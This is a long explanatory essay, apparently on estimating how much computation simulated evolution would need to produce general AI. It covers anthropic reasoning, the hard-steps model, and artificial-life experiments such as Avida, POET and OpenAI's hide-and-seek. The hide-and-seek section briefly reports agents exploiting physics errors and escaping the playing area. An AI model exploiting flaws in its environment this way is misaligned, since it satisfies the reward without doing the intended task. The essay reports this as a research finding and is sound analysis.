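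The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells her to reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, the group of observers she counts herself among. Suppose the class includes everyone God created. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 1%. The probability of heads is therefore:

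0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before she learns her room number she should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the number then favours heads by the same factor, so she ends up thinking heads and tails are equally likely.

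Under SSA, the fact that people exist barely changes the probability of Hard Intelligence. If the reference class consists of evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where evolution succeeded, whichever scenario is true. This holds only if the universe is large enough for evolution to have succeeded somewhere. In a universe with only 10^22 planets, Hard Intelligence would almost certainly leave no observers, so the existence of even one would be strong evidence against it. In an infinite universe, the existence of observers would not be evidence against it.

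SIA gives almost the opposite answer. If Non-hard Intelligence is true, there are 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA favours it over Hard Intelligence by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

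However, SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it does not favour the easiest possible evolution. We observe that intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth and that no aliens are visible. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilizations would observe both. Advanced civilizations might also simulate observers like us, and the number of simulated observers would depend more on those civilizations' resources than on how many planets evolved intelligence. Allowing for such simulations, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system, but not so rare that most of the universe's resources go unclaimed.

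Many people distrust SIA because it settles an empirical question with so little evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives a nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it is real. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* blames this result on the careless use of infinity rather than on SIA. The dispute remains open, so convincing people who reject SIA of an upper bound requires evidence from the history of life.

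### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that human-level intelligence and everything it required evolved once, in the observers' own ancestry, but not that any of it evolved a second time. If only one in a million planets with the wormlike common ancestor of humans and octopuses went on to evolve complex learning and tool use, people would still find these abilities in their own lineage. But if lineages succeed independently, the chance of also finding them in octopuses would be roughly one in a million.

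Biologists find signs of intelligence in several distantly related lineages. Octopuses use tools and communicate visually, and for their body size they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number and pass the mirror test for self-recognition. These cases count against the idea that evolution needed enormous luck to get from simple nervous systems to brains like a crow's.

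Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which luck could still have been necessary:

- Animals that behave cleverly may have brains that cannot develop further. Chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can turn their algorithms into general intelligence.
- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only once.
- The ancestor may have had some inconspicuous feature that made later brains possible. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.
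- No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so the last stretch could be the hard one.

Even if human-level intelligence evolves easily, the first species to reach it may prevent a second from doing so. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and driven many species extinct. The evolution of intelligence in crows, elephants and octopuses may also be less independent than it looks. The asteroid that ended the age of dinosaurs 66 million years ago could have opened the way for both crows and elephants, though it is harder to see how it would have helped octopuses.

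Shulman reduces the possibilities to three. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain. The third possibility matters for the choice of neuron model. If a simple model reproduces whatever made that early brain extensible, the engineer benefits from evolution's luck without having to repeat it. Otherwise, the simulation may need as much luck as Earth had.

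### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the dates of evolutionary events also suggest intelligence is rare. Earth had been habitable for about 4 billion years when humans appeared and will remain so for perhaps another billion or more. The time that intelligence typically takes to evolve has no known connection to the lifetime of a planet, so it could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, humans should have appeared when Earth was young. A typical time close to the planet's lifetime would be a coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that the typical time is far longer, and that Earth was one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved much sooner than usual.

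The argument depends on how widely one spreads the initial probabilities. Suppose the typical time is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten from a million years to 10^20 years. Ruling out everything under a billion years leaves eleven factors of ten, and ten of these lie above 10 billion years, so the probability that intelligence is rare is about 91%. Someone with good biological reasons to expect a few billion years would get a much lower figure.

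Carter's model divides the path to intelligence into steps. A hard step is one whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable, or, in the words of *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), his later revision, one "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose N such steps must happen in order, and step i has a constant chance λᵢ per year once the previous step is complete. The chance that the steps happen in N particular short intervals is about the product of the rates and the lengths of the intervals. Adding up all the possible times between 0 and T would give T^N if the order did not matter. Only one of the N! possible orders is the right one, so the chance of finishing by time T is:

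P(T) ≈ λ₁ λ₂ … λ_N × T^N / N!

Carter's original formula lacked the N! because he treated the steps as independent. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* argues that each step can happen only after the previous one, which makes success less likely than he calculated.

If intelligence requires three steps in order, each taking 50 billion years on average, and a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, the chance that all three happen in time is about 0.1³/6, or one in 6,000. Doubling the habitable time multiplies that chance by about eight.

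On the planets that succeed, the steps fall like N random points in the habitable period. The average gap between them is T/(N + 1), and so is the average time left at the end. These averages don't depend on how hard each step was, so we can't infer a step's difficulty from its date. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with five locks that take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick on average. If someone has one hour to pick all five and we hear only about successes, the three hardest locks will all seem to take about the same time. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an average of a million years would also seem to take 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

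The dates do limit the number of hard steps. If a planet completes N hard steps, the chance that it finishes with at least a fifth of its habitable time left is 0.8^N. For seven steps this is 21%, the figure Hanson calculated, and for a hundred about two in ten billion. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates the number of steps from two periods. Earth's remaining 1.1 billion habitable years suggest about 4 steps, and the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggest about 12. The paper chooses a middle estimate of at least 6 and reports that other authors mostly find between 3 and 9.

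A longer habitable future for Earth would imply fewer hard steps in the evolution of intelligence. In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) calculate that land plants could survive for up to 1.86 billion more years, rather than the usual estimate of about one billion. Dividing the 4.4 billion years already past by the 1.86 billion to come gives 2.4 steps, compared with earlier estimates of 4 or 5. But Graham and colleagues point out that a single hard step can be arbitrarily improbable, so fewer steps need not mean less luck.

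### One long run or many short ones

Ege Erdil, who also produced the energy bound of 10^45 FLOP, used the hard-steps formula to ask how much computation would make up for Earth's luck. Hanson and colleagues explain the absence of visible aliens with a model of "loud" civilizations, which expand quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy. Erdil took from this model a typical distance of about a billion light years between their origins. He estimated that a cube a billion light years on each side contains about 10^20 planets, which suggests that each planet has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of producing a loud civilization.

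Restarting the simulation until it succeeds would then take about 10^20 runs. Letting one run continue can take far less. If the chance of success grows as T^N, making the run k times longer multiplies the chance by k^N. To raise it from 10^-20 to roughly 1, k has to be:

k = 10^(20/N)

That is 10^20 for one hard step, 10^10 for two and 100 for ten. A longer run has an advantage over restarting because it keeps the steps already completed. With only one hard step, there is no partial progress to keep, so a longer run has no advantage.

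The formula holds only while every step is unlikely, so it becomes inaccurate as the chance of success rises. For ten equally hard steps, a run 100 times longer would succeed only about 2% of the time, and a 50% chance would require a run about 210 times longer. This correction is small, but unequal steps can require a much larger one, as the next table shows. Its third column assumes that all but one of the steps take ten habitable periods on average, and that the remaining step is hard enough to bring the total chance down to 10^-20.

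| Hard steps | Longer run, equal steps | Longer run, one step much harder | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 5 × 10^18 | 10^20 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 10^12 | 10^20 |
| 10 | 100 | 30,000 | 10^20 |

For a given overall chance of success, the expected time is shortest when the steps are equally hard. Erdil's factor is therefore close to the best case. Nobody can check whether Earth's steps were equally hard, because a step's difficulty cannot be inferred from the date it succeeded.

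The figure of 10^20 is also uncertain. In a later post, Hanson estimates one loud civilization per million galaxies. If a galaxy has about 10^11 planets, that is one loud civilization per 10^17 planets, which lowers the factor for two steps from 10^10 to 3 × 10^8. Intelligence could be more common still if most civilizations never become loud. But someone who rejects the model and believes the universe is infinite has no firm limit on how rare intelligence might be.

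Running a simulation for longer cannot fix every failure. Hanson and colleagues distinguish hard steps from "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately, with no second attempt. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which nervous systems evolve easily, but the first kind to appear takes over all the available niches, and only a rare kind can develop into a human brain. A planet that gets the wrong kind will never produce people, however long it lasts. If one planet in 10^10 gets the right kind, a programmer needs about 10^10 restarts, though the failed runs might take little computation if the programmer can recognise them early.

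Restarts can also run in parallel on different machines, while a longer run takes more time to finish. If a single history already takes centuries to compute, making it 10^10 times longer is a serious problem. A larger world could partly replace a longer history. If having k times as many organisms makes every hard step k times as likely per year, and each success spreads through the whole world, the chance of completing all N steps again grows by a factor of k^N.

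Programmers could also save the simulation whenever it completes a step. Suppose there are three steps, each with a one in a thousand chance of success. Starting over after every failure would take a billion runs on average, while resuming from the latest saved success would take about 3,000 attempts. Moravec similarly argues that designers should assemble parts in stages. But programmers would have to recognise each success, and Shulman warns that some hard steps, such as the evolution of a neural architecture that scales well, may not be noticeable when they happen.

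### Hard steps that an engineer can skip

Multiplying Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by Erdil's factors would count some luck that her simulation does not need. Her estimate starts with the first neurons, while his factor of 10^20 includes the luck required for life, complex cells and animals to appear. Shulman argues that early hard steps matter less for AI, because programmers already have computers and do not need to evolve multicellular bodies.

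Life began early in Earth's history, which might suggest that its origin was easy. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) argues that the early date may be a selection effect, because if later steps were slow, observers could exist only where life began early. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) reaches the more favourable conclusion stated in its title. Neither answer changes the computation needed for a simulation that starts with animals.

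The model also limits how many hard steps happened recently. If there were seven and the last produced human intelligence, the other six would fall at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years. On average, 0.8 of them would come after the first nervous systems, which appeared about 600 million years ago. The chance that any of the six came after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, 6 million years ago, would be about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step has happened since that split.

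Erdil suggested a stronger conclusion, that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. The speed alone does not show this, because in the model a hard step is a rare event with a long wait before it. If crows, elephants and monkeys all had some chance of starting such a change, hundreds of millions of years could have passed before one lineage of apes succeeded. If only apes could have started it, the wait was short and the step was probably not hard. Carter thought the last step might be hard. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) quotes his two original candidates for hard steps, the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

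Even one hard step after the first neurons would add greatly to the computation needed. If there were six equally hard steps, and the chance of completing them all within 5 billion years was one in 10^20, each would take about 3.5 trillion years on average. Simulating animals for that long at Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would take about 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times her estimate. If a single step after the first neurons accounted for all of the improbability, the total would be about 10^62 FLOP. If all the hard steps came before neurons, the selection effect would add nothing to her estimate, provided that the simulated neurons have whatever made the real ones extensible.

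### A history without hard steps

Some scientists doubt that there were any hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People think these steps were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

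Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that earlier or parallel successes may have died out without leaving recognisable traces. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned captured bacteria into permanent organs of photosynthesis only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had died out in the distant past, nobody would know that the innovation had happened twice. The other is that the first success prevents later ones, by occupying the niche or changing the environment. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

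Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the environment. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of the present level of oxygen, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach this until about 400 million years ago, so it has been suitable for them for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence normally evolves quickly because he could not think of anything that would have delayed it, but on this account a lack of oxygen did. Mills and colleagues also question how special the final step was, since many animals use tools, solve problems and show other parts of human intelligence. They claim to have produced a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it.

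Hanson concedes in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that each major transition could have waited for the right environment. But he objects that this doesn't explain why the transitions are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time the Earth has left.

The even spacing is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than it looks, because any five events spread over about four billion years will average roughly a billion years apart. Mills and colleagues calculate an average gap of 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Five random points would typically give a standard deviation of about 0.7 billion, so the actual steps are more regular than the model predicts. The match between the average gap and the remaining time is better evidence for the model, but the match is less close if plants can survive another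 1.86 billion years.

If a lack of oxygen delayed evolution, a programmer can skip the delay by supplying oxygen at the start. But if evolution was delayed because it needed a rare accident, the programmer has to run the simulation until that accident happens, or find another way to produce the result.

Hanson also argues that if there were no hard steps on the way to humans, some very unlikely try-once step must explain why the universe looks empty. That step could be in the past, for example in the planet's initial conditions, which a programmer could copy without needing the same luck. It could also be in the future, if civilizations nearly always destroy themselves or cannot spread between the stars. Intelligence could then be common even though loud civilizations are rare. The 10^20 in Erdil's calculation would reflect an obstacle that comes after human intelligence evolves, so a simulation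 of human evolution would not have to overcome it.

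## Whether simulated evolution keeps producing new abilities

Running a simulation again, or for longer, can make up for bad luck, but no amount of computation is enough if the simulation has no chance of producing intelligence. The possible designs for the simulated creatures must include intelligent ones, and genes must build bodies and brains so that small mutations often give workable results. Selection must also keep rewarding new abilities after the creatures have mastered the old ones. Earth met these conditions, but a programmer who replaces its chemistry with something simpler has to recreate them. The main evidence on how hard that is comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software.

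### Designs that nobody knows how to list

Lin's review of Cotra's report lists a search space of architectures among the requirements for rerunning evolution. An architecture is the overall plan of a network, including which parts connect to which and how they update. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Lin thinks evolution searched a much larger space than the algorithms of 2020 cover, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Signals in the brain run backwards as well as forwards, and its neurons seem to follow more complicated rules than artificial ones. The brain's wiring also changes during life, while programmers usually fix an artificial network's wiring before training starts.

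Lin would measure a space of designs that includes animal brains and calculate how much computation various search methods would need to find a human one, rather than counting the work of neurons. Trying every design would give an upper bound too large to be useful. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs with four possible letters each, so there are about 10^1,800,000,000 genomes of that length. The size of a space is also a poor guide to how hard it is to search, because a path of small improvements can lead to the target even in a vast space, and a small space may not contain the target at all.

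A commenter on *a review of the bio anchors report*, the post in which Lin shared the review, wrote that the programmer may define the search space too narrowly and exclude whatever is special about the brain, or too widely, so that the search never finds it even with 10^44 FLOP. The commenter thought Lin would give this problem a probability of about 50% and Cotra 10%, and considered 5% generous. Lin agreed that the dispute came down to different intuitions, and added that this one uncertainty might dominate the debate about when AI will arrive. The judges of a contest in which the review won a prize wrote that the evolutionary estimate may not be a bound if nobody can specify a suitable space.

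Smaller searches give some reason for optimism. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search through simple programs in which good ones are extremely rare. The search started with empty programs, changed them at random and repeatedly selected the best performers. It produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network to reduce its errors. But such a program is short, and researchers already knew what a working one looks like. Other searches start with more human help. Google Research's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* says that "a good amount of expert knowledge" went into the components that evolution combined. Programmers normally make sure that a search space contains the methods they already know to work, but they can't do this for general intelligence until someone knows how to build it.

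A simulation that copied Earth's chemistry would certainly be capable of producing intelligence, but simulating every atom in living things would take about 6 × 10^76 FLOP. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only abstract neurons, and a simulation that uses them might not be capable of producing intelligence.

The simulation also needs a workable way for genes to build a brain. The human genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the genome cannot list every connection. Instead, it controls how the brain grows, and the details of that process determine what a mutation can change.

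Computer programs have a similar problem. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction may identify its destination by position number, so inserting one instruction earlier in the program can send the jump to the wrong place. In Avida, a platform for experiments on self-copying programs, a jump instead goes to a place marked by a matching pattern, so it still works after the insertion. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), note that this makes the programs more robust to mutation. A person had to think of this design, and a simulation of brains would need many such choices.

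### Tierra and Avida

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and only copied itself, and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Mutations soon produced parasites about half as long, which had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions symbiosis among the later behaviours. The programs evolved many ways to copy themselves faster or exploit each other, but they gained nothing from doing anything else.

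Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, changed this. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they gave programs extra processor time for performing tasks, so that useful programs reproduced faster. Lenski and colleagues used Avida to test whether evolution can produce a complex ability through simpler ones. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could only reproduce. Programs ran faster if they performed any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The simplest operation doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU marks every position where two strings agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

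EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population the researchers studied most closely, it appeared after 111 steps of genetic change and depended on 35 instructions. The mutation one step earlier had destroyed a simpler ability and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but EQU didn't work when the researchers reversed that mutation.

In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. These populations tested an average of 21.5 million programs, compared with 12.2 million in the successful group, so a shortage of trials does not explain the difference. No successes in 50 runs suggests a success rate below about 6%, compared with 46% when all nine operations earned rewards. When the researchers removed the rewards for only one or two of the simpler operations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. No particular intermediate step was essential,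 but without rewards for any of them, EQU became something like the hard steps described in the previous section.

The researchers rewarded only the nine logical operations they had chosen. In the population they studied most closely, the winning lineage could perform all nine after 306 of its 344 steps. After that, programs could still copy themselves more efficiently, but no further logical ability earned a reward. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a 2014 study, added parasites to Avida. Hosts that evolved alongside parasites became more complex than hosts that evolved alone, which suggests that enemies can supply some of the selection pressure that a programmer would otherwise have to design.

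### What counts as open-ended

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new adaptive structures with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) gives roughly this definition but notes that the field has no full consensus on a definition. Under this definition, a population's evolution is not open-ended if its genes change forever but the changes are useless.

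One way to separate useful changes from random ones is to measure how long they last. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and others developed statistics of evolutionary activity for this purpose. Suppose that component i, which might be a gene or a species, has existed for aᵢ time steps, and that D components exist now. The new activity is:

A_new = (1/D) × Σ aᵢ

The measure A_new counts only components that have recently lasted longer than chance would explain. Researchers estimate what chance would explain by running a copy of the simulation in which births and deaths happen at the same rates as in the original, but at random. If A_new stays above zero, useful new components are still appearing, and if it falls to zero and stays there, adaptation has stalled. In 1997, Bedau, Packard and their colleagues compared fossils with two artificial systems and found that cumulative activity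 trended upward only in the fossil record.

A later set of measures, the MODES toolbox (2019), follows lasting lineages and tracks change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that all such measures require the researcher to decide in advance what to count, while an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty nobody expected. A count of new instruction sequences in Tierra, for example, would miss old programs starting to cooperate. A measure may therefore level off while the system is still producing novelty, or keep rising because of differences that don't matter.

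### Changing worlds and rival teams

A programmer can avoid writing a fixed list of tasks by letting the tasks evolve too. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) did this in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, with simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. POET periodically creates new courses by altering those on which a walker already does well enough (*Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment*, 2021). It trains each walker on its own course, then tries walkers on other courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better there.

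POET solved many courses that walkers could not learn by training on them directly. A control method that gradually raised the difficulty towards a chosen course also failed on some of them. Walkers apparently often prepared for a hard course by training on other courses that nobody would have planned to use. But the original POET could alter only a few features, such as gaps and stumps, and new solvable courses became rarer as the run went on. A 2020 successor, Enhanced POET, could generate much more varied terrain and was still producing new courses when its run ended.

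In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used competition to create new tasks. At OpenAI, they trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with boxes and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see a hider. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network after rewards and penalties, so the experiment is evidence about competition rather than natural selection.

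Play went through six stages, starting with simple running and chasing. After 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps out of reach. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to move a box to the shelter while standing on it. Finally, the hiders learned to lock every box before building.

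Agents needed enough computation per update to develop all six strategies. The default training used 64,000 chunks of experience for each update, and training with 16,000 or fewer never reached the stage of locking ramps. Agents also reached fewer stages when the starting layouts were less varied. Baker and colleagues nevertheless describe the range of strategies as "inherently bounded" and doubt that it would go beyond these six. The skills were also narrow. On three of five new tests, the trained agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch, but they were slightly slower to learn to build a shelter around an object, even though they had already built shelters in millions of games.

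Agents could ride on boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. Other agents escaped from the playing area or exploited errors in the physics. Selection in a simplified world may keep rewarding tricks that work only there, so some of the new behaviors have no value outside the simulation.

### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that can reproduce. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tried starting without one. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, written in a language derived from Brainfuck, which has very few commands. They used no fitness function to score the programs. In each round, or epoch, they joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair for up to 8,192 steps, and separated them again.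 While running, the programs could overwrite themselves and each other.

Self-copying programs took over in 40% of the runs within 16,000 epochs. In runs of 128 epochs, this happened only 3 times in 1,000, so replicators were rarely present at the start. They also appeared without random mutation, and the researchers concluded that they arose mainly because programs rewrote one another.

Some of the same researchers have since revised that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a replicator when it first appears, instead of waiting for it to take over. They then compared the original process with simply generating random programs:

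| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them valid commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the valid half | 94,000 |

Since the programs are 64 bytes long, the value 64 makes it easier to line up the start of the copy with the start of the original. Interaction between programs mattered for spreading replicators rather than for finding them. Knierim and colleagues also blocked programs from combining pieces that earlier copying had built up, and replicators still appeared but no longer took over. The first replicator therefore did not result from a long accumulation of simpler parts.

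The table also supports Lin's concern about search spaces. Choosing better frequencies for the bytes reduced the search by a factor of about 300, but only because the programmers understood what a replicator needs. Changing the language can matter even more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. One that they wrote by hand quickly took over, but the shortest they could write had 60 bytes. In a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs.

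The replicators kept changing after they took over. In experiments using the instructions of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, early replicators gave way to better ones that used commands that copy whole blocks of memory. The researchers describe the evidence of growing complexity as anecdotal and leave open how far complexity can grow. One possible limit is that the interpreter, the program that determines what each byte does, never changes. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the experiments of Nils Barricelli, who studied self-reproducing numbers on an early computer in the 1950s and treated the rules of interaction as something to vary.

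### Recent attempts to get past the plateaus

Much recent work tries to remove limits that programmers impose. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) uses Lenia, a simulated world of smooth, moving patterns that look like microbes. It scores patterns against each other, partly by how distinctive they are, so a population can never reach a final best score. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) builds on Hiroki Sayama's idea of using a hash function, which turns any input into an arbitrary but repeatable number, to assign a fitness to every combination of parts, however large. The possible rewards are endless, but they follow no pattern, so the fitness of one combination is little help in predicting that of a larger one. In nature, by contrast, a good eye remains useful to an animal that evolves a better brain. *Genesis* (2026), unrelated to the physics engine of that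 name, is a platform for studying open-ended evolution without any fitness function.

Other projects use trained AI models as a source of novelty. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model Gemma-3 repeatedly proposes a new target for a simulation to evolve towards, and a second model measures novelty by comparing each image with earlier ones. The method produced more variety from one target to the next, but the sequence can lack coherence because Gemma-3 receives only the latest target. *TerraLingua* uses language models as the agents in its world and sets them no goals.

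These methods may be useful to engineers, but they can't show that evolution would produce intelligence from simple beginnings, because they use models that learned from text and pictures made by intelligent people.

### How small the experiments are

The published details allow a rough estimate of the computation in three of these experiments. An Avida run in 2003 had 3,600 programs executing an average of 30 instructions in each of 100,000 updates:

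3,600 × 30 × 100,000 ≈ 10^10 instructions

In a run with random programs, 65,536 pairs each executed at most 8,192 steps per epoch for 16,000 epochs, or at most about 10^13 steps in total.

In hide-and-seek, agents learned to lock ramps after 31.7 billion frames of play. Games had four agents on average, each using a network with 1.6 million parameters that takes about 3 × 10^6 FLOP per decision. Assuming training takes four times as much computation as acting alone, the total is 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Learning to ride on boxes took three times as many games, and the network applies some of its parameters to many objects at once, so a reasonable round figure for the whole run is 10^19 FLOP.

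The next table treats one instruction as one FLOP and uses Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode's brain.

| Experiment | Computation in one run | Time one nematode's brain would take | Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida, 2003 | 10^10 | 12 days | 10^31 |
| Random programs, 2024 | up to 10^13 | 30 years | 10^28 |
| Hide-and-seek, 2019 | 10^19 | 30 million years | 10^22 |

Together, the 10^21 nematodes in Cotra's estimate would perform as much computation in a microsecond as the entire hide-and-seek run. Operations in these systems are not equivalent to operations in a worm, but no plausible conversion would close a gap of 22 orders of magnitude. The successes of such small experiments, and their failure to produce anything like an animal's intelligence, are therefore almost no evidence about whether a full-scale simulation would work.

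### Too little computation, or something missing

One explanation for the plateaus is that the experiments are too small and their worlds too simple. Organisms in Avida ran out of rewarded operations to evolve, the hide-and-seek agents ran out of new ways to use boxes, and the original POET ran out of new obstacles. Enhanced POET supports this explanation, since it kept producing new courses when it had a wider range of terrain. If the explanation is right, a larger and more varied world would produce more abilities, but would require the computation estimated earlier for simulating the environment.

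The other explanation is that the simulations lack something that more computation would not supply. They may need a genetic system that can itself evolve, as Earth's presumably did, or a way for individuals to join into larger ones, as cells did in animals. They may also need a good method of recombining genes. Knierim and colleagues believe that living things make powerful use of recombination, but they consider finding a good version for computer programs an open problem. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU and the random programs in SUBLEQ show that a search can test many candidates and still fail because of how it was set up.

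The two explanations overlap, because a person usually has to add something to a world to make it richer. Enhanced POET needed a new way of describing terrain, and running the old version for longer would probably not have had the same effect. Baker and colleagues did not expect more training in the same yard to produce a seventh stage. The assumption that enough computation would suffice looks false for these systems as they stand. It could still be true of a better system, and Earth shows that at least one suitable arrangement exists, but nobody has identified a suitable one that is simple enough to run with 10^41 FLOP.

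Researchers could narrow the question by running one system with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much computation and changing nothing else. If lasting novelties kept appearing at each scale, computation would look like the main limit. If they stopped at the same point every time, researchers would have to find out what the system was missing before adding more computation.

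## How much of evolution's effort an engineer could skip

An engineer with a working system would not need to repeat everything that happened on Earth. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and intelligence is only one of the traits that can do so. Much of the neural computation counted so far may have contributed nothing to human minds. If an engineer can leave it out, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is too high for artificial evolution, even if it is right for the history of life.

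### Where natural selection is inefficient

Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons why natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. It acts on every trait that affects survival, including many that an engineer has no use for. For example, parasites and their hosts' immune systems can evolve against each other for millions of years without either species becoming more intelligent. Intelligence also has drawbacks, such as a brain that needs more energy and a body that takes longer to mature, and these can outweigh its benefits. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits much from its ability to learn. When selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays later improvements that build on it.

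Evolution's search is also wasteful. Reliably fatal mutations keep occurring, and natural selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A species can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists further away. An engineer who noticed this could make the search explore more widely for a while, or use a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder. The engineer could also run each brain for less than a lifetime if a shorter test were enough to judge how good it is.

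Cotra points out that ecology set the sizes of animal populations. The number of worms in the soil, for example, depends on food and space, so there is no reason to expect it to minimise the computation needed to evolve intelligence. She thinks it was probably far too large. She adds that natural selection works with a very noisy signal, because luck plays a large part in which animals reproduce. An engineer could test the desired behaviour more directly.

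Shulman and Bostrom expected these savings to come to many orders of magnitude but found no basis for estimating whether that meant 5, 10 or 25. The table applies those savings to three of the totals for neurons.

| Starting total | Saving of 10^5 | Saving of 10^10 | Saving of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode-based count, 10^41 FLOP | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, 4 × 10^47 FLOP | 4 × 10^42 | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^22 |
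| Multicompartment neurons, 4 × 10^51 FLOP | 4 × 10^46 | 4 × 10^41 | 4 × 10^26 |

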